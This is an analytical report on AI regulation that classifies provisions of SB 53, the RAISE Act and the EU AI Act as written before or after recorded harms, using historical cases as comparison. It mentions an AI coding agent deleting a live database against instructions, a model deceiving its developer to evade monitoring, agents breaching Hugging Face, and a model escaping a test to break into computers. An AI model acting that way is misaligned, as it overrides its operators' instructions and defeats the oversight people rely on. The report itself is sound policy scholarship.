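# AI rules written before harms occurred and AI rules written after incidents

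## How to tell whether a rule came before or after the harm

Most laws written specifically for artificial intelligence are only a few years old. Some were written before the harm they address, and others after it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report events linked to catastrophes, though no such catastrophe has happened. Adam's Law, which covers companion chatbots, is named after a child who died.

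Some people conclude from that contrast that lawmakers who act early guess badly about the risk, while others conclude that lawmakers who wait learn about the risk only at victims' expense. Anyone who wants to settle the argument from the record must first decide which rules came before the harm and which came after, and that is harder than the two California-style extremes suggest.

A rule is anticipatory if lawmakers adopted it before anyone anywhere had recorded the harm it addresses. A rule is reactive if lawmakers adopted it because of harm that had already happened, and cited that harm. A rule is mixed if it was drafted before an incident that led lawmakers to pass or change it, or led an authority to enforce it.

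All three terms describe where a rule came from, not what triggers it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges companies to report a "serious incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this term covers mainly harm that has occurred, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Such a duty applies only after harm occurs, whether lawmakers wrote it in anticipation of harm or in response to it.

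### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke into or disrupted someone else's system. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Two events from the summer of 2025 illustrate the difference between a harm and a demonstration that harm is possible. In July, an AI coding agent (a program that can act through software tools as well as answer questions) reportedly deleted a live database on the programming platform Replit, during a freeze on changes and against repeated instructions. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in it, but nobody documented a customer who was harmed this way. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) deliberately separates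 the two kinds of event, which greatly affects how many records count as harms. Of its 487 records, 184 involve a real consequence for a real party. Another 285 are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, and only five of those involve harm.

Other definitions of "incident" draw the line elsewhere. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reserves the word for actual harm and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection with volunteer contributors, uses "incident" for both harm and near harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to international aviation rules that require investigators to look into near misses without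 assigning blame. AI has no widely adopted system of that kind, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so many of its near misses probably go unrecorded.

### Dates, citations and the world without the event

There are three tests for classifying a rule. The date test compares the date of the rule's first draft with the date of the event. The draft date is more useful than the adoption date because bills take years to pass. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text dates from June 2024. If the draft is older than the event, the event cannot have led to the draft, but it may still have led to the rule's adoption or changed its text, which would make the rule mixed.

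However, a rule that follows an incident was not necessarily caused by it. The citation test therefore looks at what lawmakers cited as their reasons in the recitals that open a European law, the findings that often open an American one, or the sponsors' speeches. This evidence is useful but somewhat weak, because a sponsor who has had a bill ready for years still has a strong reason to mention a recent victim when the vote is close.

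The counterfactual test is whether the provision would exist, in roughly this form, if the event had never happened. Nobody can observe this directly, but an earlier bill by the same sponsor, or the same clause in a place where nothing had gone wrong, suggests that it would. When the tests lead to different conclusions, a draft written before the event should count for more than a speech made after it.

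### Where the tests strain

A rule may follow a harm that happened abroad. COMPAS, a program that several US jurisdictions use to estimate whether a convict will reoffend, was widely criticized for linking high risk to membership of an ethnic minority. The Commission's 2021 proposal later listed criminal risk assessment among its high-risk uses. In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, an early study of how incidents feed into AI regulation, Lupo (2023) finds it plausible that the American case was one of the Commission's motives, but says he cannot measure its influence. On that evidence, the rule is not anticipatory, because the harm was already on record in the United States, but it is not clearly reactive either, because its makers are not known to have cited the case. The classification of a provision like this is better left unsettled until someone finds such a citation.

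Almost every AI harm has a precursor that did not involve AI. Lenders discriminated long before software scored their applicants, and forgers doctored photographs long before deepfakes (images, video or sound that AI fabricates or alters). If these precursors counted, hardly any rule could be anticipatory, so a rule counts as reactive only if the thing it targets had already caused a recorded harm. For a deepfake ban, that means harm from an actual deepfake. Likewise, an AI reporting duty copied from aviation is not reactive just because air crashes preceded it.

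Some harms can't be traced to a single event. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These figures are rough, extrapolated to all chatbots from OpenAI's data on its users and from web traffic. The AI Incident Database yielded two matching cases for 2024. When a rule responds to a statistic like this, the statistic's publication date has to stand in for the date of an event. If the rule's makers relied on the figure and said so, the rule is reactive.

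A new product can alarm lawmakers without hurting anyone. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the European institutions were still working on the AI Act, and the final text included duties for general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal had lacked. A rule that follows a product release or a near miss still counts as anticipatory unless its makers also cited harm. The label is slightly awkward because the lawmakers did react to something, so it helps to record what alarmed them alongside the label.

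### Why the unit is the provision

Clauses in the same statute can have different histories, so labelling the whole statute as written before or after the harm will usually be wrong for some of them. Lupo looked at government uses of AI in the AIAAIC repository, a public list of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Police work accounted for 39.8% of the incidents, and the justice sector for 5.6%, or eleven incidents. The Commission's draft listed uses in both fields as high-risk. The police entries therefore came after a fair number of recorded incidents, while the court entries largely preceded recorded incidents in their field.

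These tests can be applied to one clause of SB 53. The law requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues reproduce the four events that qualify. Three involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

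1. *Date.* The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, so the wording is at least that old. The first event to put such laws to a real test, the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by AI agents, came in July 2026. Whether or not the breach fits the clause, it cannot have prompted it.
2. *Citation.* The clause names no event and no victim. It does mention evaluations designed to elicit deception, which suggests that the drafters knew the behaviour from laboratory tests. A test that hurts nobody is not an incident.
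3. *Counterfactual.* There is no event to take away, so there is no reason to think that the clause depended on one.

The clause is anticipatory. It would become mixed if California rewrote it because of the July breach, but a rewrite alone would not change its class. New York's RAISE Act at first tied safety incidents to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars in damage. Its final version adopted California's definition instead. This changed the text considerably but not its class, because the legislators were following another state's wording rather than responding to an incident.

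### What the public records contain

The date test requires a date for the harm, which researchers usually look for in three public collections. The AI Incident Database belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors check them. The database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses this definition in its study of 962 entries. The database's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, August 2026). AIAAIC works in much the same way, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from it.

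The OECD's automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. It draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and uses language models to sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. One recent "hazard" was a speech in which the head of the British intelligence service MI6 warned about AI. One recent "incident" was a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before the victim lost any money. The monitor also follows each story for only four days, so later coverage of the same event can appear as a new entry. An entry is a reason to read the article, but it does not prove that anyone came to harm.

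Lupo's 2023 study compared collections like these with the Commission's draft AI Act. He used the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and a map of AI systems with 430 cases, all of which relied on media coverage. He called their quality "moderate" because people entered and classified cases somewhat arbitrarily and no outsiders checked the people who maintained the collections. The incidents only partly matched the draft. Autonomous vehicles made up 8.72% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database but were missing from the Commission's high-risk list. Lupo hoped that the AI Act's reporting duty would produce better data.

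### What they miss

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a weakness that Lupo could only describe. It compared the AI Incident Database, which is based on press reports, with California's collision records, which are unusually solid because companies testing driverless cars on the state's roads must report collisions within ten days. The state received at least one collision report in each of the 85 months studied, but the database had no driverless-car incident in 54% of them. When the researchers used the same method to sort each month into a phase of risk for both sources, the results agreed barely more often than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Part of the gap is unsurprising, since newspapers ignore minor collisions. But a car crash on a public street is about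 as visible as AI harm gets, so less visible harms are presumably recorded even less often.

Mengesha and colleagues explain why some harms never enter an incident database. A harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it has to exist, survive, and reach someone who reports it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition. A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily meets these conditions. Their example of a harm that doesn't meet them involves a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes in a country where people do not speak English. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the pattern.

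Several other studies support this. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that large, English-speaking AI companies are over-represented. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz looked at who had noticed the problem in 480 entries of the AI Incident Database. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had identified 456 of the problems, and internal monitoring had identified only 24. Mumtaz and colleagues coded the cases by automated keyword search, so the exact split is uncertain, and companies probably fix some failures that never become public.

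Incidents are also sometimes added to the database long after they happen. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 109 additions from February to April 2026, many of them older cases found by searching Balkan and other non-English media. One of these, about fake videos from 2023 that used the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, was still missing from the database in 2025.

Gaps in incident databases tend to make rules look anticipatory when they were responses to harm. Suppose legislators hear of an injury from a hospital or a constituent and write a clause to prevent the next one. If no newspaper covered the injury, a researcher who later checks the databases will find no prior harm and may call the clause anticipatory. Hearing records and sponsors' statements are a better place to start, but even then "anticipatory" can only mean that a search found no earlier harm. The opposite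 mistake is also possible. If a database lists a warning or a foiled attempt as an incident, a later rule may seem to be a response to harm that never occurred.

The official reports Lupo put his hope in may not help much. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Act sends them to different authorities and does not require those authorities to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure either.

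## How disasters produce law, and how law is made without one

Many terrible events change no law. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but do not often lead to legislation. But after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) give both examples in *During Disaster*. They suggest that on a subject as divisive as guns, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem and crowd out the other's.

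### From an event to a statute

The best-known explanation of why some events lead to laws comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem for government because of statistics, experience with existing programmes or a striking event. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions and drop the ones that look unworkable or unacceptable. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

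A law becomes possible when the problem, policy and political streams come together. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity. Someone has to join the streams, and he called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs. They "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", according to a line quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*.

Kingdon's theory predicts that a solution adopted after an event will usually be older than the event. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has time to consider options from scratch, and that most policy windows close unused.

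A disaster starts to lead to law when journalists report it, and legislators hear of it at about the same time as everyone else. People sympathise with a named victim and blame a culprit. A legislator who already has a bill presents it as the remedy, and the others then have to vote before journalists move on to other stories.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for the push that gets a problem noticed, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) considers this too broad. In 1997 he had proposed a definition that made the concept measurable. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm is concentrated in one place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can know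 beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

Kingdon wrote that a disaster could "bowl over" everything else on the agenda. Birkland expects most disasters to draw a burst of attention, but he expects the agenda to change only if government goes on to examine the failure that the disaster exposed. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, report that a single event seldom opens a window for policy change, and that windows more often open as experience with a problem accumulates. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned from the disaster, since many laws passed after disasters only put more money into existing programmes.

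Slow harms fit this account badly. Cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year by 1966. According to Lupo, that toll helped shift the aim of regulation from preventing collisions to making manufacturers build cars that protect people in a crash. No single crash could have caused that shift. It probably helped that the campaign had found a culprit in General Motors, which had hired private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a critic of the industry. The company's president had to apologise to a Senate committee a few months before Congress passed the car safety law.

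The event may also have little to do with the rule. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep among the events behind Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops. Neither involved such a crop, and the cloning harmed no one. Opposition rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. National bans followed the alarm, though no harm from the crops themselves had been recorded.

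### Law without a disaster

Major laws also pass without a disaster. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, used citations to measure the importance of American financial statutes, much as a search engine ranks pages. It found that crises explained the timing of major securities laws well, but the timing of banking laws much less well. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a history of seven major laws passed between 1913 and 2020, includes close elections and a merger of very large banks among the triggers.

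Lawmaking without a disaster has no theory as well known as Kingdon's, but his streams suggest what has to take the disaster's place. Experts have to make the danger believable before anyone can point to a victim. A template from existing law helps, because legislators can copy a structure they already trust. Opponents have to be weak or divided, since there is no public anger to overcome them. The rule should also cost little at first, either because hardly anyone sells the product yet or because the duties start later. If this is right, rules made in advance should tend to resemble older rules, and should be hardest to keep in place when the costs arrive.

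They also face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to say how it should change. By the time they know the effects, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, implies that early rules will be easier to impose than late ones but more often badly aimed. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve it. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse once they discovered a mistake.

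### Two drug laws

Two deadly products shaped American drug law, which has been in force for decades, long enough to judge whether it works. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without testing whether it was safe. A bill to replace that act was introduced in Congress in 1933, but industry objections delayed it.

In autumn 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had not tested the mixture for toxicity. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had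 no legal grounds to seize it.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Much of this fits Kingdon's account, since there was already a bill, a committed sponsor in Senator Royal Copeland, an obvious culprit and a large number of victims. However, Congress added the most important clause after the deaths. It required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. That clause is therefore reactive, although the statute as a whole is mixed.

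The 1962 amendments began as an effort to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the industry since 1959, and his 1961 bill would have required companies to license their patents to competitors after a few years and to prove that their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962, his opponents had stripped the bill of most of what he wanted.

Then Americans heard about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies after doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave it to pregnant women. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly refused to clear it for sale in the United States, but the company seeking approval had already supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors there for trials. *The Washington Post* told her story in July. In August the Senate passed a strengthened bill by 78 votes to 0, and the president signed it in October.

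The final law left out the patent provisions. Its main new requirement was that companies prove a drug effective in well-controlled studies. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but unsafe, and the 1938 law had already given Kelsey the power to keep it off the market. Other clauses were more relevant to the thalidomide case. They tightened control over experimental drugs, required doctors to seek patients' consent in trials, and ended a rule that let an application take effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

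American drug regulation still rests on both laws. When the FDA applied the 1962 standard to about 3,400 products already on the market, it found roughly 1,000 of them ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the standard had also more than halved the number of new drugs, and economists have since disputed how much of the fall the law caused. But the effectiveness rule was a serious proposal from a long investigation, even though a scandal about something else got it passed.

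### A weapons ban and a set of laboratory rules

Governments banned blinding laser weapons although there was no confirmed case of an army using a laser designed to blind people in battle. By the late 1980s, several countries were working on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance. The International Committee of the Red Cross gathered military, medical and legal experts to study the problem, and campaigned for a ban. Governments meeting in Vienna agreed to one in October 1995.

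All four conditions were present. The experts could describe the injury precisely, because doctors knew what a laser does to a retina. The template was a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, to which governments could add protocols. The strongest opponent of a ban, the United States, changed its position weeks before the agreement. Armies also gave up little, because they had hardly begun to deploy blinding lasers and could keep the lasers they valued more. The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to blind unaided eyes permanently. It allows rangefinders and target designators, even if they blind someone incidentally.

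The protocol banning blinding lasers came into force in 1998. More than 100 states have joined it, and the lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. This shows that governments can agree on a ban in time, but it is weaker evidence that a ban would hold against a weapon that armies badly wanted. The harm was also easier to foresee than Collingridge argued is usual for a new technology, because blinding people was the device's purpose.

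The dangers of recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, were much harder to judge. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked other scientists to suspend certain experiments, partly because altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier.

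The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, turned this into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and banned some experiments. They were binding only on institutions that took federal research money. Over the next two years, Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

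The feared epidemic never came, but the precautions might have prevented it, so researchers tested the danger directly. They exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour-causing virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

Asilomar's critics can fairly say that the scientists overestimated the risk and delayed useful research, but the mistake, if it was one, lasted only a few years. The NIH could change its guidelines without a vote in Congress, and the researchers who had to follow them were producing the evidence for changing them. Collingridge recommended something close to this. A statute with the same rules would probably have taken much longer to loosen.

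### The dispute over crisis legislation

Scholars of American financial law have argued for two decades about whether crises produce bad statutes. The argument began with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act required independent audit committees, limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies certify their internal controls. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the global financial crisis, renewed the argument.

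The legal scholar Roberta Romano criticized Sarbanes-Oxley in 2005 and later extended the criticism to Dodd-Frank. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), she says legislators who want to be re-elected find it easier to explain "doing something" than waiting, even though nobody yet understands the causes of a crisis while it is happening. Congress therefore turns, she argues, to "off-the-rack" proposals that policy entrepreneurs had designed for other problems. She says the research available before and after 2002 gave little support to Sarbanes-Oxley's main requirements, and that they apparently did nothing to help financial institutions withstand the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

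Dodd-Frank left much of the substance to regulators. It called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary regulators had missed 104 deadlines for rules. Romano suspects that delegation mainly lets legislators take credit for acting and blame an agency if the policy fails. She doubts that the motive was to wait for better information.

She also complains that mistakes in crisis laws take too long to fix. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements, and decades to repeal the 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking. She therefore wants crisis laws to let regulators grant exemptions and to include sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

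John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that reform follows crashes, but in his view Congress would do nothing if it waited for calm. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he argues that the financial industry wins in normal times because it is cohesive and well funded, while investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised. A crisis briefly makes it worthwhile for a political entrepreneur to organise the investors. Coffee traces this pattern back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720 and says that only a catastrophic market collapse has let lawmakers overcome the industry's resistance to comprehensive reform.

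Coffee concedes that crisis laws often have flaws but says these usually disappear quickly. He worries more about what he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a reform passes, regulators carry it out with growing hesitation, enforcement weakens, and eventually legislators cut the law back. By 2012, regulators had already relaxed Dodd-Frank's rules on executive pay considerably.

Romano and Coffee disagree about a fact as well as a value. She thinks crisis laws are too hard to remove, while he thinks they are too easy to weaken. Both can be right about different parts of the same law, because a requirement can remain law for years with little enforcement. A test of durability therefore has to include enforcement as well as repeal.

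The premise they share, that financial reform depends on crises, is weaker than either suggests. Romano (2024) classified 25 important American banking statutes, counting one as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Only ten qualified, six of them from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and 1990s. The other fifteen show that banking reform can pass without a crisis, although crises took up a minority of the years, so ten may still be more than chance would produce. Coffee's claim is better supported for securities law, where Ohlrogge found a strong link. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* finds that policy entrepreneurs rarely get their proposals through without substantial changes, which weakens the charge that Congress adopts ready-made ideas.

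The evidence that crises reduce scrutiny is stronger. According to *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, bills that become crisis laws often receive no legislative hearing and pass the House of Representatives by large majorities under rules that limit amendments, whereas important laws from calmer times usually reach the House floor under open rules or by unanimous agreement. Reduced scrutiny makes careless drafting more likely, but this evidence does not measure how well the laws worked.

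Rules written in calm periods can also be bad. Romano's example is the Basel accords, which set international rules for how much capital banks must hold. Central bankers and regulators spent years on them, but the second version relied on banks' own ratings of their risks, and she calls the result an utter failure. The deeper cause, she argues, is that finance changes faster than regulators can learn about it, which is as much a problem for rules written in advance as for rules written in a panic.

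The drug laws suggest that preparation matters more than timing. Kefauver's staff had spent more than two years investigating the industry before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, so the 1962 law had received much of the scrutiny that Romano finds missing from crisis laws. The think tank Chatham House reaches a similar conclusion about international crises in the debate over whether AI governance must wait for a disaster. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments could act through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and the reforms left lasting institutions. COVID-19 killed millions but produced few lasting international institutions, partly because the World Health Organization was already weak and governments blamed one another.

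### What American AI policy documents cited

By 2020 the press had reported AI scandals including wrongful arrests, biased face recognition, a sexist hiring algorithm and crashes of self-driving cars. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined whether such events had entered US federal policy. He used 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, that the government had listed as key to its AI strategy. He coded their paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned.

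Schiff sorted the focusing events into two groups. The "traditional" group covered military and geopolitical developments, technical advances, adoption by industry and government, computer victories at games, and concerns expressed by experts. The "transformative" group covered scandals, disasters and protests. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96% of the events mentioned were traditional. Of the indicators mentioned, such as statistics on the workforce or on unfair treatment, 84% were traditional.

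Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, but mostly without reference to anyone who had been hurt. Warnings from prominent people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were also rare. So neither a disaster nor expert alarm seems to have driven this early agenda. Economic growth and international competition appear far more often.

Schiff's definition of a focusing event is much wider than Birkland's, so it inflates the traditional share. It includes, for example, a computer's victory at a board game, which is sudden and famous but harms nobody. Birkland's definition would exclude most of the traditional events and change the percentages considerably. The small number of documents that cite a scandal or disaster would stay the same, and that number is more informative than the percentages. Schiff also coded everything himself, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed.

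The larger limitation is that almost all the documents came from the executive branch, and agencies writing research strategies have little reason to name a victim. Schiff did not study congressional hearings or legislators' messages to voters, and he acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators without appearing in agency reports.

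## The European Union's AI Act: written in advance, then delayed and amended

The European Commission's stated reasons for proposing the AI Act in April 2021 resembled those in the American documents that Schiff studied. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, cites rapid technical development and heavy investment by other countries as background, and says the EU has an interest in becoming a world leader.

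The Commission could also have cited past harms. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a briefing published two months later by a Stanford University institute, opens with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 and the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Michigan in 2019. The Act therefore addresses some harms that were already on record and others that nobody had yet seen.

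### A product-safety law for software

The Commission modelled the Act on existing EU law for toys, lifts and medical devices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Act as a module of the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU rules from 2008 on how products reach the market. Legislators state in general terms what a product must achieve, and European standards organisations write the technical details. The law presumes that manufacturers who follow those standards comply with it. An independent body must also check the design of some riskier products. National authorities monitor products once they are on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market.

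A ready-made template like this helps legislators act without a disaster to prompt them. But it assumed that a product has a known purpose when it goes on sale and that the standards would be ready before the duties applied, and both assumptions later caused trouble.

The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and banned a few. It classed others as "high-risk" if the AI is a safety component of a regulated product or serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit or policing. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate and secure. They must also monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents. For chatbots and deepfakes, the proposal mainly required companies to tell people that they were dealing with AI. It placed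 no new duties on most other uses.

### Which parts came before the harm

The 2021 proposal contained four bans. Two covered systems that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways, either through techniques that people cannot perceive or by exploiting their age or disability. Both are anticipatory, because the Commission pointed to no product that did this. Its example was a hypothetical talking toy that encourages children to do something dangerous. In a near miss eight months later, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug, but she did not do it.

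Chinese local governments had been experimenting with scores for their residents for years before the AI Act banned social scoring by public authorities. European police forces had also tried live face recognition in public places before the Commission proposed to restrict it. The Commission did not cite anyone who had been hurt by either practice, so it is unclear whether these two bans count as rules written before harms occurred or after incidents.

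Parliament and the member states added more bans before they adopted the Act in 2024. One forbids companies from building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. This is probably the closest to a reactive ban in the 2024 text, because the American company Clearview AI had already built such a database, and the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities had each fined it in 2022.

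The high-risk list also mixes uses that had a record of harm with uses that did not. Police uses had a record, as Lupo's counts showed, while court uses mostly had none. Hiring had one too. In 2018, journalists reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruitment program that marked down women's applications. In its recital on hiring, the Commission warned of discrimination against women, among others, but did not mention the Amazon case. For AI inside toys, lifts or machines, the Commission mostly extended existing safety law to a new kind of component and cited no accident.

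### The chapter on general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal based legal duties on an AI system's intended purpose. A hiring program has an obvious purpose, but the model behind ChatGPT has many uses, from drafting rejection letters to writing poems. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about a year and a half after the proposal.

The member states negotiated their position of December 2022 before the release, and it already provided for some duties for general-purpose systems. The separate chapter on models came later and was disputed almost until the end of negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy still wanted voluntary codes of conduct for the most capable models.

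The final chapter requires every developer of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a trade publication, these developers must also evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and misuse, and report serious incidents to the Commission.

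The systemic-risk duties are anticipatory, since ChatGPT's release injured no one. The copyright duties are harder to classify. By early 2023, a few months before Parliament wrote its copyright provisions, artists and the picture agency Getty Images had sued the makers of image generators. Those provisions may be reactive if a disputed claim counts as recorded harm.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act writes the uncertainty about systemic risk into law as a flexible and unclear category instead of resolving it. The criticism is fair, since companies need to know what they must look for. But legislators could hardly have precisely defined a harm that nobody had observed, and a narrow guess in 2023 might have aged worse than a vague one.

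### A definition that does not fit

By July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that had adopted a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In the EU, the duty depends on the term "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

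- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These are the harms to expect from a faulty machine or a biased decision. The definition refers to a "system", meaning something people can use for a task. A "model" is a component of a system, and the chapter on models has its own duties. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that legislators never adapted the definition when they added that chapter, even though the chapter relies on it.

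*AI Act incident notification*, an early critique from mid-2024, noted that the Act's account of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects such as major accidents, but its definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has already happened.

Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, where it copies data but damages no equipment. Nobody is hurt, the company is not critical infrastructure, and no serious breach of fundamental rights occurs. The event could then qualify only as harm to property, and LawAI notes that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, the developer would not have to report the event, although OpenAI did report a similar one in July 2026.

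The Commission tried to fix this without changing the law. In its 2025 guidelines on the model rules, it said it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice for developers, which the Commission approved, has similar wording. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the lawyers' network act legal, gives a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

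Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. A developer who wanted to keep quiet about a breach could cite the Act's own definition, and the Commission would have to argue from the law's purpose. Separate draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain "serious incident" in more detail, but they cover only high-risk systems and expressly exclude models.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers models that a company uses only internally. In *Recital 115*, the official explanation of the duty on the European Commission's website, legislators wrote that a model's "development or use" might cause a serious incident, which suggests that they had accidents before release in mind. But the Act essentially applies to models on the EU market, and LawAI considers its reach over purely internal models uncertain.

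### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would have postponed them until standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case these never came. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

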